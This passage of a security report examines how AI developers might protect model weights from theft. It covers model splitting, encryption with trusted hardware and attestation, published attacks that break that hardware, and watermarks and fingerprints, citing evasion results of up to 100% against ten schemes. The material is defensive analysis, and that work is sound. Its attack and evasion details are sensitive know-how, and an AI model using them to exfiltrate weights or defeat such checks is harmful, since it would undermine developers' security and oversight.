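Brown and colleagues' tests of a simpler scheme give another reason for caution. The scheme periodically changes pairs of tables inside each layer without changing the layer's function. But certain combinations of the two tables never change, and a thief who holds both can use those combinations to bring copies from different times into a common form. Brown and colleagues did this for one layer of a 1.5-billion-weight model and got it working again after only tens of training steps. When they tried to recover the whole model, they found it a much harder learning problem.

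The Pluralis method is stronger on this point because its changes span the boundary between two participants. The product VU stays constant, but someone who holds only one side can't calculate it. Still, the single-layer result shows that a thief may find a shortcut that takes far less compute than ordinary retraining. The 60% figure is for one attack on one small model.

Long and colleagues tested language models with up to about 1.5 billion weights, and they simulated the group of participants on a single machine. Real networks have delays and dropouts, and may leak information in ways that the simulation left out. The security also depends on most participants being honest. Their formula for the chance of a successful theft is roughly

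(number of intervals) × (3pR)^S

where p is the attacker's share of the computers, R is the number of copies of each block, and S is the number of blocks. With 20 blocks, ten copies of each and an attacker who controls 0.1% of the computers, the chance over a year of 30-second intervals is less than one in a trillion trillion. At 5% of the computers the approximation breaks down, and the exact version gives the attacker a better than even chance within about an hour. It assumes that the group reassigns blocks at random in every interval, which a sensible group would avoid, but the example shows how quickly the protection can disappear.

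Splitting a model so that nobody can assemble its weights also has a safety drawback. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could then inspect the weights properly or switch the model off, and people running a harmful service could take advantage of that.

### A company that owns every server

Martic and colleagues designed model splitting for parties who want a veto over each other's use of a model, and Long and colleagues designed their version for strangers. In both cases the parties are already separate. A company that owns all its servers, by contrast, has one security team, one set of senior administrators and often one system for managing every machine. Its shared weakness is likely to be much larger than the 2% in the storage example. An intruder who controls the whole cluster can also copy all the parts at the same moment, when they fit together.

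The company could make breaches of different parts somewhat independent by placing the parts with different cloud providers and giving each to a different team. A single corrupt employee could then steal only one part, much as under a two-person rule. But a popular service needs many copies of every part, and each copy is another target. If a model has three parts, each running on ten servers, and each server has an independent 10% chance of being breached, a thief has a 65% chance of getting any given part and a 28% chance of getting all three. If each part were on only one server, the chance of getting all three would be 0.1%. Splitting the model is still safer than putting the complete model on all 30 servers, which would give the thief a 96% chance of getting it.

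Splitting a model between sites also conflicts with tight limits on outgoing data. A token of text takes about 16 bits. When Llama 3.2 1B passes a token from one block to the next, it sends 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 33,000 bits. If a site normally has to send this much, the developer can't cap its outgoing data close to the amount of text customers read. The developer could still apply a strict cap where the finished text leaves the last site, but would have to secure the links between the sites separately.

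Inside one company, a more natural use of periodic weight changes is to disrupt a slow theft. If a thief needs 188 days to send out a compressed model, as in the earlier example, and the weights change every day, the pieces come from 188 different versions. This only works if the thief can't save one complete version inside the network and send that out instead. Compressed to one thirty-second of its size, the 3.6-terabyte model would be about 113 gigabytes and fit easily on an ordinary drive. The developer would therefore need to control where programs on the inference servers can store data.

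Secret sharing for stored copies is easier to justify. It doesn't slow the model down, the extra storage is cheap compared with training, and a company can put three storage sites under separate management without redesigning its service. Splitting the running model makes more sense when two or more organizations own it jointly and already have their own staff, buildings and networks.

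## Encrypted weights and models that run only on approved hardware

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. AES, the standard method for stored files, uses keys of up to 256 bits. A thief who copies a well-encrypted weights file without its key cannot run the model. An activation lock similarly makes a stolen phone unusable, though the thief can still sell the phone's parts, which has no equivalent for an encrypted file.

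Encryption also means the developer has a much smaller secret to protect. The 3.6-terabyte model in the earlier examples is about 100 billion times as long as its key. A developer can keep the key in a purpose-built device that uses it without revealing it, which would be impossible for terabytes of weights that many servers need. But a cap on outgoing data would not stop the key from leaking. At the 3.6 hidden bits per token in Brown and colleagues' example, 72 tokens, or about 54 words, could carry the whole key.

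Encrypting files in storage and in transit is routine. But the weights have to be decrypted when the model runs, because computing with encrypted weights is far too slow. On an ordinary server, the decrypted weights sit in memory, where an intruder with administrator rights can copy them. Trusted hardware is meant to prevent this with processors that set aside a protected area that even the operating system can't read, and encrypt the data this area keeps in main memory.

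### How the key reaches the processor

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI developer, explains how to run a model this way. Simplified a little, the steps are:

1. The developer writes a loader, a program that only decrypts a model and runs it, and records the loader's hash as approved.
2. The developer encrypts the weights, puts them in ordinary storage, and gives the key to a key service that will release it only to an approved loader.
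3. A server starts the loader in a protected area. The hardware measures the software, which means computing its hash. Changing one character of the program would change the result.
4. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the protected area, can decrypt it.
5. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement and the public key. The key service can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer. This is remote attestation.
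6. If the signature and the measurement are correct, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it to the loader, which decrypts the weights.

The weights still have to get from the main processor to the GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's protected mode needs a protected virtual machine on the main processor. The main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again before sending them across the server to the GPU, which decrypts them on arrival.

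In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the same sequence lets a developer send an encrypted model to machines that somebody else owns. The owner can start or stop the service but can't read the model. This could have prevented a leak like Mistral's, in which a customer's employee passed on a copy. It would have suited LLaMA less well, because Meta was sharing that model with researchers, who often want to examine or change the weights.

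### Deployment and slowdown

Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer trusted hardware in their clouds, and NVIDIA has built it into its H100 and newer Blackwell chips. Products for language models mostly aim to protect customers' data. In its *Confidential Computing Primer*, Cohere describes one that runs models in protected virtual machines, and its *Security Model* gives the goal as keeping prompts and responses private. BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds* reports the March 2026 launch of a product designed to protect weights. The two purposes overlap because a thief would have to break the same protection to get the weights as to read customers' prompts, as perfectforward argues in *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*.

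No leading developer appears to have announced that it decrypts its frontier weights only inside trusted hardware. Speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid it. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, and Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, all measured the slowdown:

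| Source | Hardware | Task | Lost speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Running language models | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Running a model with 7 billion weights | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Running a model with 30 billion weights | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s (Blackwell) | Running a model with 229 billion weights, well configured | About 3% |
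| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but they also report losses of 30–40% with poorly configured software. Their explanation accounts for much of the spread. The main processor sends the GPU a stream of small instructions, and in protected mode each takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a simulated step with 181 instructions, protection raised the time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software recorded the instructions in advance and sent them as one batch, the time rose only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds.

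Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange data, which the hardware has to encrypt. If a 10–13% slowdown raised costs in proportion, it would have added $8–10 million to GPT-4's reported training cost. The test used only eight GPUs in one machine, while frontier training uses thousands. NVIDIA's encryption doesn't cover the network between racks, so a large training run would need separate protection there.

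Weights can be readable during training even if the developer encrypts them afterwards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying the readable copies once the encrypted version exists, because a thief could otherwise steal a readable copy instead.

### CloakLM and partial shielding

According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), NVIDIA's protected mode restricts access to the GPU's own memory but doesn't encrypt the weights stored there. Someone who could read the memory chips directly might therefore get the weights. Asad and Grunseid describe GPU memory as encrypted, but they tested only speed and assumed the security claims were true, so *CloakLM* is probably more reliable on this point.

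CloakLM, a software tool, makes such a copy harder to use. Normally, a model's layers are loaded into GPU memory in order and in long unbroken stretches, so a thief can reassemble them from the raw data. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them in 2-megabyte pieces, and the server keeps a map of where the pieces are so the model can use them. The tool can also reshuffle the pieces periodically, and it fills the connection to the GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying through it.

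Jain and colleagues assume that the thief is outside the server and that the server's operating system, drivers and other software are all trustworthy. The thief might control a neighbouring machine or another customer's GPU, or have attached a device to the connection between processor and GPU. Trusted hardware is designed for nearly the opposite case, in which the thief may control everything on the server outside the protected area. CloakLM would give no protection against the thief in Brown and colleagues' example, who has taken over an inference server and could read the map.

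Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against two published attacks. In the first, the attacker had a raw copy of GPU memory, the model's architecture, and a correct answer to check against. The attack rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time with it. In the second, which they emulated in software, the attacker observes data on its way to the GPU. CloakLM cut the accuracy of a stolen two-category image classifier from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing.

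In the memory test, the attack tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave the right answer. The 32 pieces in 64 megabytes can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10^35 orders, but the numbers inside each piece are still unencrypted and in sequence. A thief who could tell from those numbers which pieces belonged together would have far fewer orders to try, and the team didn't test that. They define success as making reconstruction harder than training an equivalent model, and the failure of an attack after eight hours is far too little evidence of that.

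CloakLM's overhead is small. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in normal running when it reshuffled at most once every thousand steps. Each reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the extra traffic added 9–36 seconds to start-up, depending on the model. CloakLM also increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes, but that delay would matter little to an undetected thief. It makes sense as an addition to trusted hardware, which is how its developers present it, but it is a poor replacement.

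With partial shielding, the developer puts only a small, essential part of the weights in protected memory and leaves the rest on an ordinary GPU. The exposed weights are sometimes disguised by a secret rearrangement that only the protected part can undo. Martic and colleagues' experiments give the idea some support, since even a tiny missing layer took a lot of training to replace. But partial recovery of the image models took much less training, and a thief would start with nearly all the other weights. Data also has to pass back and forth between the two parts while the model runs. Partial shielding might suit phones and older servers without protected GPUs. On recent data-centre chips, it might make the model a few per cent faster than full protection would, which is a weak reason to leave most of the weights exposed.

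### Attacks on trusted hardware

Makers of trusted hardware don't promise to stop someone who physically tampers with a running machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, describes the awkward result that a cloud customer is supposed to distrust the cloud company as operator of the software but trust it as owner of the building.

Four attacks published in 2025 and 2026 show how much rests on that trust, and two of them don't need physical access at all:

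| Attack | Access needed | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel keys for signing attestation reports, and a signing key inside an AMD protected machine |
| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the host's software | Protected memory on AMD servers, and the ability to forge attestation reports |
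| BadFuse (2026) | Control of the host's software | The secret from which an older AMD chip derives its attestation keys |

The physical attacks are cheap. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says the device used in that attack costs less than €50. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Both devices sit between a memory module and its socket, and both attacks exploit a shortcut in the encryption. If a server chip writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times, so an observer can recognize the repetition. Intel's earlier system for PCs avoided this but could protect only a small amount of memory.

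The keys that TEE.fail exposed matter more than the data on any one machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server and used it to sign false reports. They also presented another computer's attestation as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's checks while running GPU work without any protection. If a developer's key service accepted any genuine chip, a thief could extract a signing key from a server they had bought and use it to request the key that decrypts the weights, without entering the developer's data centre.

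Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same reason for not planning a fix for a similar attack. SecurityWeek reports that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw behind Battering RAM, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't update the memory encryption in existing chips. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* records a fix for a different flaw that required physical access, although AMD considered that one out of scope too.

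A developer can instead limit which chips the key service accepts. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that ordinary attestation doesn't show whether a machine is in a physically secure place. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that an organization sign the unique identifier of each processor it owns. The key service then checks this signature as well as the attestation report, which takes about five milliseconds. A key stolen from another machine doesn't help the thief, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the other machine's identifier. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips.

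Restricting a model to approved chips doesn't stop someone with physical access to an approved machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) relays a report that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes, so the developer still needs guards, cameras and rules about working alone.

Guards don't help against the software attacks. *Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack in which someone who controls the host misdirects data inside the chip while it starts up. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time. It takes place on the victim's own server, so a list of approved chips wouldn't stop it either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another attack, BadFuse, which starts with outdated firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. AMD's design is supposed to stop old firmware from producing the attestation keys of newer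 versions, but the researchers extracted the secret used to produce the keys for every version. A compromised chip could then presumably pass as fully updated.

These software attacks target AMD's system, so they don't show that every kind of trusted hardware has failed. But they mean a developer shouldn't treat a valid attestation report as proof that the weights are safe. Trusted hardware is supposed to stop remote intruders, and AI models are making their attacks cheaper.

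### Keys, firmware and the people who approve software

A thief who can't use the encrypted file has good reason to target the key, the firmware or the loader. A developer's list of people who can access the weights should therefore include everyone who can change the key service's rules, approve a loader, update firmware or add a chip to the approved list.

The key service is the most obvious target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a developer that keeps its encrypted weights and key service in one cloud account. An attacker who takes over the administrator's login can give themselves permission to decrypt the weights without attacking any hardware. The developer can run its own key service elsewhere, but it must then build and secure that service. The strictest option is to create the key inside the protected area and never let it out. RAND effectively requires this at its top two security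 levels, although some current systems make it difficult.

Someone who can alter the loader before the developer approves it doesn't need to steal the key. The altered program would run on genuine hardware with a valid attestation report, receive the key, and could then send the weights out. Attestation shows which program is running but can't show that it is free of malicious code or bugs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting each party inspect the source code and build the program separately, then comparing the results. They also recommend using as little outside code as possible.

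A developer that fixes a flaw in its loader also needs to remove the old version from the approved list, or a thief can run that version and exploit the flaw. The key service can also stay offline except when a server is starting up, because a server needs the key only when it loads the weights. This would be easier for a small internal model than for a public service that adds servers all day.

Two-person approval suits changes to the key service and the approved list, since few people need to make them. If there are ten such people and each has a 0.1% yearly risk of compromise, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one is compromised in a given year is about 1%, and the chance that at least two are is about 0.005%. As before, this assumes that the risks are independent.

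### Copying the file now and decrypting it later

A thief who gets only the encrypted file can keep it and hope to read it one day. Security researchers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The danger depends on which kind of encryption the thief has to break.

The stored file uses symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values. The best known general method for a quantum computer would reduce the search to roughly 2^128 steps, which would still take about ten trillion years at a billion billion steps per second. A thief is much more likely to get the key from a poorly secured backup or a bribed employee than by searching for it.

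Sending the key to the server usually involves public-key encryption, as in the temporary key pair described earlier. Many systems use older public-key methods that a large quantum computer could break. A thief who had recorded both the encrypted file and the message delivering its key could use such a computer to recover the key and read the file. Developers can switch to methods designed to resist quantum computers, such as the US standard ML-KEM. BriefGlance reports that Corvex's product already uses ML-KEM.

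The newer methods carry some risk too, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic list mathematical breakthroughs among the threats to encrypted models. An advance against lattice problems could weaken ML-KEM, but it wouldn't by itself weaken AES or make a stolen file readable. Key delivery is therefore less secure in the long term than file encryption. A developer can reduce that risk by sending the key over a public network as rarely as possible.

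Attestation signatures are less exposed to a delayed attack than encrypted messages are. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists a signature method based on elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer could forge those signatures. But a forged report is useful only while a key service still accepts it and still has the key, whereas a thief can decrypt a recorded message long after the developer has shut everything down.

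Other models may also catch up with the stolen one before the thief can decrypt it. The developer can make waiting even less worthwhile by destroying every copy of the key when it retires the model. Changing the key isn't enough, because the old key still decrypts the stolen file.

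## Watermarks and fingerprints that identify a stolen model

If encryption and the other protections fail and a thief gets a readable copy of the weights, the developer will want to recognize its model if it turns up on a public website or inside a competitor's product. Recognizing the copy wouldn't get it back, but it could help the developer find the leak, sue, or persuade other companies to stop dealing with the thief. The developer's ability to recognize a copy raises r, the chance of being identified, in the thief's calculation.

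A watermark is a hidden mark that the owner adds on purpose. A fingerprint is any trait that matches a suspect model to its source, whether somebody planted it or it arose naturally in training. Researchers use the two words inconsistently. For example, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, count model watermarks as one type of fingerprint. In practice, the more important difference is what the owner needs for a check:

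| Type of evidence | Example | What the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the weights | Tiny changes to many chosen weights | The suspect file |
| Watermark in the behaviour | An unusual answer to a secret question | Plain text answers |
| Watermark in the behaviour | Unusual familiarity with secret texts | The probability the model gives each token |
| Natural fingerprint in the weights | The way weights vary from layer to layer | The suspect file |
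| Natural fingerprint in the behaviour | Odd answers to specially constructed questions | Plain text answers |

If someone leaks the weights publicly, the owner can download them and use any of these methods. But a thief who sells access to a stolen model keeps the weights private, so the owner can usually see only the text that customers see. The thief has no reason to show the probabilities behind the model's answers, as some services do.

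A watermark on generated text differs from all of these. It slightly favours certain words so that someone can later tell that an AI wrote a passage. The developer's software usually adds this watermark while choosing each token, so a thief who runs the weights with different software can leave it out. For this reason, *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) argues that most text watermarks may not survive the theft of a model. The paper proposes building the preference for certain words into the weights, so that ordinary text from a stolen copy would still carry the mark.

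### A watermark in the weights, step by step

Brown and colleagues, who studied how far a thief could compress a model, also tested a watermark for tracing stolen copies. It hides a 128-bit message that records a time and a place, such as a data centre or server. There are about 3 × 10^38 possible messages, so a developer could give every copy a different one and change it every day. The developer could then tell from a stolen copy where and when the thief took it.

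The thief's later training will probably corrupt some of the bits, so the message needs an error-correcting code. The simplest such code repeats each bit three times and takes a majority vote. Brown and colleagues used a BCH code, which calculates check bits from the message and adds far fewer bits than repetition would. Their encoded message is 511 bits long, with 447 message bits and 64 check bits.

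Next, the owner spreads the coded bits over randomly chosen weights in one layer, changing each weight by a small amount, and keeps a secret list of the chosen weights and whether each went up or down. To read a bit back, the owner looks up its weights, reverses the sign of those marked "down", and adds them all together. The ordinary values mostly cancel out, while the changes add up in the same direction.

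The size of each change was

6σ / √R

where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights (how much they typically vary) and R is the number of weights chosen. If 10,000 weights carried a single bit, each would move by 6% of σ. The changes would add up to 600σ, compared with about 100σ for the random total of the ordinary values. The owner can also subtract the original weights first, which leaves only the mark and whatever the thief has changed.

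To protect the mark from further training (fine-tuning), Brown and colleagues calculated the direction in which a sample of such training would push the layer, and made their changes at right angles to it. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre processor. After they fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the coded bits were wrong, and the code still recovered the whole message.

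The 3% ceiling is higher than it should be for a code of this length. The closest match in Han's table in *BCH Codes* has 448 message bits and can correct 7 errors in 511 bits, or 1.4%. A 3% rate would be about 15 errors. For a 128-bit message, leaving out the unused positions would shorten the code to about 192 bits, and 7 errors would then be 3.6%, but Brown and colleagues don't say they did this. Even with the shorter code, if each bit had a 3% chance of being wrong, more than 7 would be wrong about 22% of the time. The actual error rate was presumably well below the ceiling, since the message came back intact.

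The larger uncertainty is whether the watermark would survive what a thief does to the file. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal. They used about 800 times as much training to repair their compressed models as they used to test the watermark. A thief who compresses the weights to about one bit each may also erase the small changes that carry it. They marked only one layer and assumed that other layers would behave the same way.

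### Newer watermarks and an attack on ten schemes

A thief could scramble a simple watermark with the kind of changes described earlier, which alter a model's weights but not what it does. *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) bases its watermark on combinations of weights that stay the same under such changes. Brown and colleagues use the same kind of combinations to line up pieces of a model stolen at different times.

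Guo and colleagues at Lenovo also give each user a separate key. Several users might compare or average their copies to find the differences, so the scheme adds noise elsewhere to hide the marked positions. The researchers report that the watermark survived these attempts, as well as fine-tuning, compression and the deletion of less important weights. They tested models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Checking for the watermark requires the model's weight file.

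Two later proposals report similar resistance. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a watermark that survived fine-tuning, compression and distillation, with very few false matches. *SAME* (2026) gives the model a private vocabulary that the owner can use in ordinary-looking tasks, and reports that this withstood fine-tuning and several removal methods. But in all three cases, the watermark's designers also chose the attacks used to test it.

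Tests by outsiders have gone much worse. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten schemes, most of which rely on secret questions with known answers. They assumed that the thief has the weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the secret questions. Evasion here means the share of the owner's questions that fail to identify the model:

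| Schemes | Highest evasion rate |
|---|---|
| Eight of the ten | 100% |
| EditMF, which plants facts about invented novels | 94% |
| Domain-specific watermarks, which mark text on one subject | 65% |

Most of the attacks lowered the model's average score on four benchmarks by less than 5–10%. The models were small, with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights. Some schemes were harder to evade when the owner accepted looser matches. For example, asking about EditMF's invented novels in several ways reduced evasion to about 70% on a Llama model.

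Even if 65% of a stolen model's answers evaded detection, the owner could probably still identify it. The owner counted an answer as marked if an unmarked model would produce a similar result less than 1% of the time. If 35 out of 100 answers pass that test, when only about one from an unmarked model would, the owner can be nearly certain of a match. To avoid this, the thief would have to work out which subject the owner was asking about and block those questions.

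Even a 5% loss of quality from disguising a stolen model could matter to a thief if the model is only slightly better than a free one. But a thief who never lets strangers use the model has no need to disguise it, and so avoids that loss.

Nasery and colleagues' results show that surviving fine-tuning is poor evidence that a mark will survive a determined thief. Most of the ten schemes they attacked had passed tests of ordinary changes before anyone attacked them deliberately. An owner checks all ten through the model's text answers, so the results don't show that watermarks in the weights are equally weak.

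### False matches

An owner who tests enough models will eventually accuse somebody innocent. Suppose a test identifies the stolen model but also flags 1% of unrelated ones. If the owner scans 10,000 models on a sharing site and only one is stolen, the test will also flag about 100 unrelated models. A false-match rate of one in a million would lower the expected number of false matches to about 0.01.

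Researchers usually set the threshold by running the test on models they know to be unrelated. *ForgetMark* (2026) adjusted its threshold this way until it saw almost no false matches. But the number of models tested limits how much this can prove. If 100 unrelated models produce no false match, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Few research teams test nearly enough models to support a claimed false-match rate of one in a million.

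An owner can identify a stolen model more reliably by combining many weak pieces of evidence. In *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025), the owner trains the model on 100 ordinary news texts, then tests a suspect model for signs of training on each one by comparing its output probabilities for the text and for slightly altered versions. This requires access to those probabilities. The threshold allows a false positive rate of up to 5%, so an unrelated model should test positive on about 5 of the 100 texts, while marked models tested positive on at least 97. If errors were independent, an unrelated model would reach even 20 only about once in ten million tests. They may not be independent, because an innocent company could have trained on the same articles, so an owner should choose texts that nobody else has.

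Even if a developer had issued a million different 128-bit messages, a random string of that length would match one of them with a probability of only about 3 × 10^-33. This rules out coincidence, but the developer would still have to show that it chose the secret positions before the dispute began, perhaps by depositing them with a third party, because someone free to choose positions afterwards could find almost any message.

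Natural fingerprints are more prone to false matches because similar training can produce similar models. *Holmes* (2025) describes a test that wrongly identified image classifiers as stolen from one another, probably because they had learned common features from similar pictures. A dishonest accuser can also create a false match deliberately. *SELF* (2025) reports that carefully chosen inputs raised the similarity score between two unrelated language models from 28% to 95% under HuRef, an existing method, without changing either model.

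Natural fingerprints also don't show who owns the model. *iSeal* (2025) points out that anyone with the weights can measure the same traits and claim to be the original developer. A planted mark that depends on a secret key avoids this problem, because a thief without the key can't demonstrate the mark.

A dispute from 2025 shows how hard such evidence is to judge. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the weights in certain matrices vary from layer to layer. They found a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They accused Huawei of building its model from Qwen, which Huawei denied. Most pairs among the 12 models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, though some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. The Pangu result is therefore unusual, but 12 models are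 too few to show how often independently trained models look this similar.

*DistDNA* (2026) warns that similar answers can't prove that somebody copied the weights. It recommends supporting documents or evidence from the weights themselves, and a way for the accused to contest the result. This suggests marking both the model's behaviour and its weights. The behavioural mark could give an owner enough reason to go to court, and the court could then order an inspection of the suspected copy, where the mark in the weights would be stronger evidence.

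### Burglar stickers and hidden car trackers

Police have long encouraged people to mark their valuables, and researchers have measured whether this deters burglars. *Property Marking* (Laycock, 1985) evaluated a scheme in three South Wales villages. Police went door to door with free pens, which residents used to write their postcode on televisions and other goods. Residents also received stickers to show that they had marked their property, and 72% of the 2,234 households displayed one.

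| Burglaries | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with a sticker | 91 | 35 |
| Homes without a sticker | 37 | 39 |
| All homes | 128 | 74 |

The two groups started with similar rates, at 5.6 burglaries per 100 homes with stickers and 6.0 per 100 without. The following year, the rates were 2.2 and 6.3. The similar starting rates make it less likely that the stickers only appeared to work because cautious people put them up.

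But the marks themselves may have contributed very little. On the estate with the most burglaries, thieves also took less cash from fuel meters in participating homes, although nobody had marked the cash. Laycock had considered the sticker more important than the mark from the beginning, because burglars who saw it would know that the residents were worried about burglary and might be watching. Letters from the chief constable, police visits and television coverage added to the publicity.

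Results elsewhere have been mixed. Laycock cites an American study by Heller and colleagues in which burglaries of participating homes fell by 33% in Seattle and 25% in St Louis. City-wide rates did not fall, and the researchers found no evidence that marking led to more arrests or more returned goods, or made stolen goods harder to sell. A Swedish trial by Knutsson found no reduction even for participants, but fewer than 30% of households took part.

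Newer schemes use an invisible liquid with a unique composition for each household. The Danish Ministry of Justice's *Burglary prevention* (2018) describes a trial in Aarhus where participants put up stickers to increase burglars' sense of risk. Over 15 months, burglary rates were 3.8% for homes with stickers, 4.6% for homes that had requested the liquid but had no visible sticker, and 6.2% for the comparison group. Households chose whether to display the sticker, so the difference between the first two groups may reflect other precautions they took.

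*A quasi-experimental evaluation of the impact of forensic property marking* found that burglary in part of an English city fell by 82% in the first six months compared with three control areas. Fewer than a third of homes had received a marking kit, so homes without marked property must have benefited too. Vehicle crime and property damage also fell. Police had put up street signs about the scheme, and burglars couldn't easily tell how many homes had joined it.

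Hidden car trackers offer a better test of secrecy. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) studied Lojack, a small radio transmitter that police can use to find a stolen car and that thieves can't see. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where Lojack became available, while other crimes changed little. Since thieves couldn't avoid the cars with trackers, owners without one benefited as well. Ayres and Levitt estimated that people who bought a tracker received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

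Car thieves knew that Lojack existed but not where it was. A developer could likewise announce that it marks all its weights but keep the positions and secret questions to itself. A mark that nobody knows about may help catch a thief but can't deter one. Some residents in Wales refused to display a property-marking sticker because they thought it would attract burglars, but a frontier developer has little reason to worry about this because everyone already knows its weights are valuable.

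Announcing a watermark that doesn't exist would probably deter fewer thieves than adding a real one, even though much of the effect on burglars seems to come from publicity. The developer's own engineers are among the people a watermark is most likely to deter, and they would know it was fake. Faking it would also save very little money if a real watermark takes a tenth of a second to add.

The main difference is that Lojack led the police to the car, while a watermark doesn't send a signal and is useful only if the owner finds the model and tests it. Burglars may also take less notice of warnings once they see that nobody gets caught, and the same could happen with warnings about watermarks.

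### After a match

The best-known leak of a watermarked model is Mistral's. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the leaked file "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model" in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. ("Quantised" means compressed.) Mensch didn't say what kind of watermark it was or whether it helped the company identify the customer whose employee had leaked the model.

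Mistral may not have needed the watermark to identify the model, because people online had already noticed that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's other models and guessed where it came from. The company also appears to have treated the leak lightly. Mensch publicly suggested that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still available when VentureBeat published its article. The case shows that at least one developer was marking its models by early 2024, but it provides little evidence about whether marks deter or catch anyone.

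The leak does show why each customer should get a differently marked copy. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) proposes this for organizations that license a model's weights. It assumes that only the owner has the unmarked original. If an unmarked copy remains on a forgotten server, a thief can take it and the watermark is useless.

A mark also identifies the copy that was stolen, not the person who stole it. If the mark is traced to one server on one day, the developer can check who had access to that server, which is more useful when few people did. An innocent administrator could still come under suspicion if an outsider had stolen their password. Even if the developer never finds the thief, it can fix the weakness in its security.

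Identifying a model's origin has had consequences in at least one related case. In 2024 a team released Llama3-V without saying that they had based it on someone else's open-weight model. Nasery and colleagues report that people compared the two models' answers, and the resulting criticism led the team to withdraw theirs. The team hadn't stolen the original, which anyone could download, but they had a public reputation to lose.

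A company selling a stolen frontier model would have more to lose. The developer could sue for theft of trade secrets and ask a court to stop the sales. Cloud providers could close the company's accounts, and customers might leave rather than depend on a product that a court could shut down. Copyright is a less certain basis for a lawsuit because courts may not treat weights as a protected creative work. Lawsuits also help less if the weights are already public.

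The chance that a thief is identified depends on several steps. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the developer becomes suspicious of the company's product and tests it, a 90% chance that the mark is readable, and an 80% chance that the evidence is good enough to act on. Then r is

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43

In the earlier example, the copy was worth $100 million, the operation cost $100,000 and the thief would lose $20 million if identified. With a 10% chance of identification (r), the thief needed more than a 2.1% chance of getting the weights to expect a gain. If r is 43%, the thief needs more than an 8.7% chance.

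Suppose that an intelligence service runs the same model in a closed facility, and the developer has only a 1% chance of ever testing it. The chance of identification falls to 0.7%, and the thief needs only a 0.2% chance of success. A perfectly readable mark would raise the chance of identification to just 0.8%. Even a successful identification would probably cost the service much less than $20 million.

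A state might still expose the model by sharing it with companies that sell to the public, or by letting so many people use it that someone leaks the file. If the state limits the model to a small group, the developer may never learn of the theft.

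## How much a working stolen copy is worth, and how to lower it

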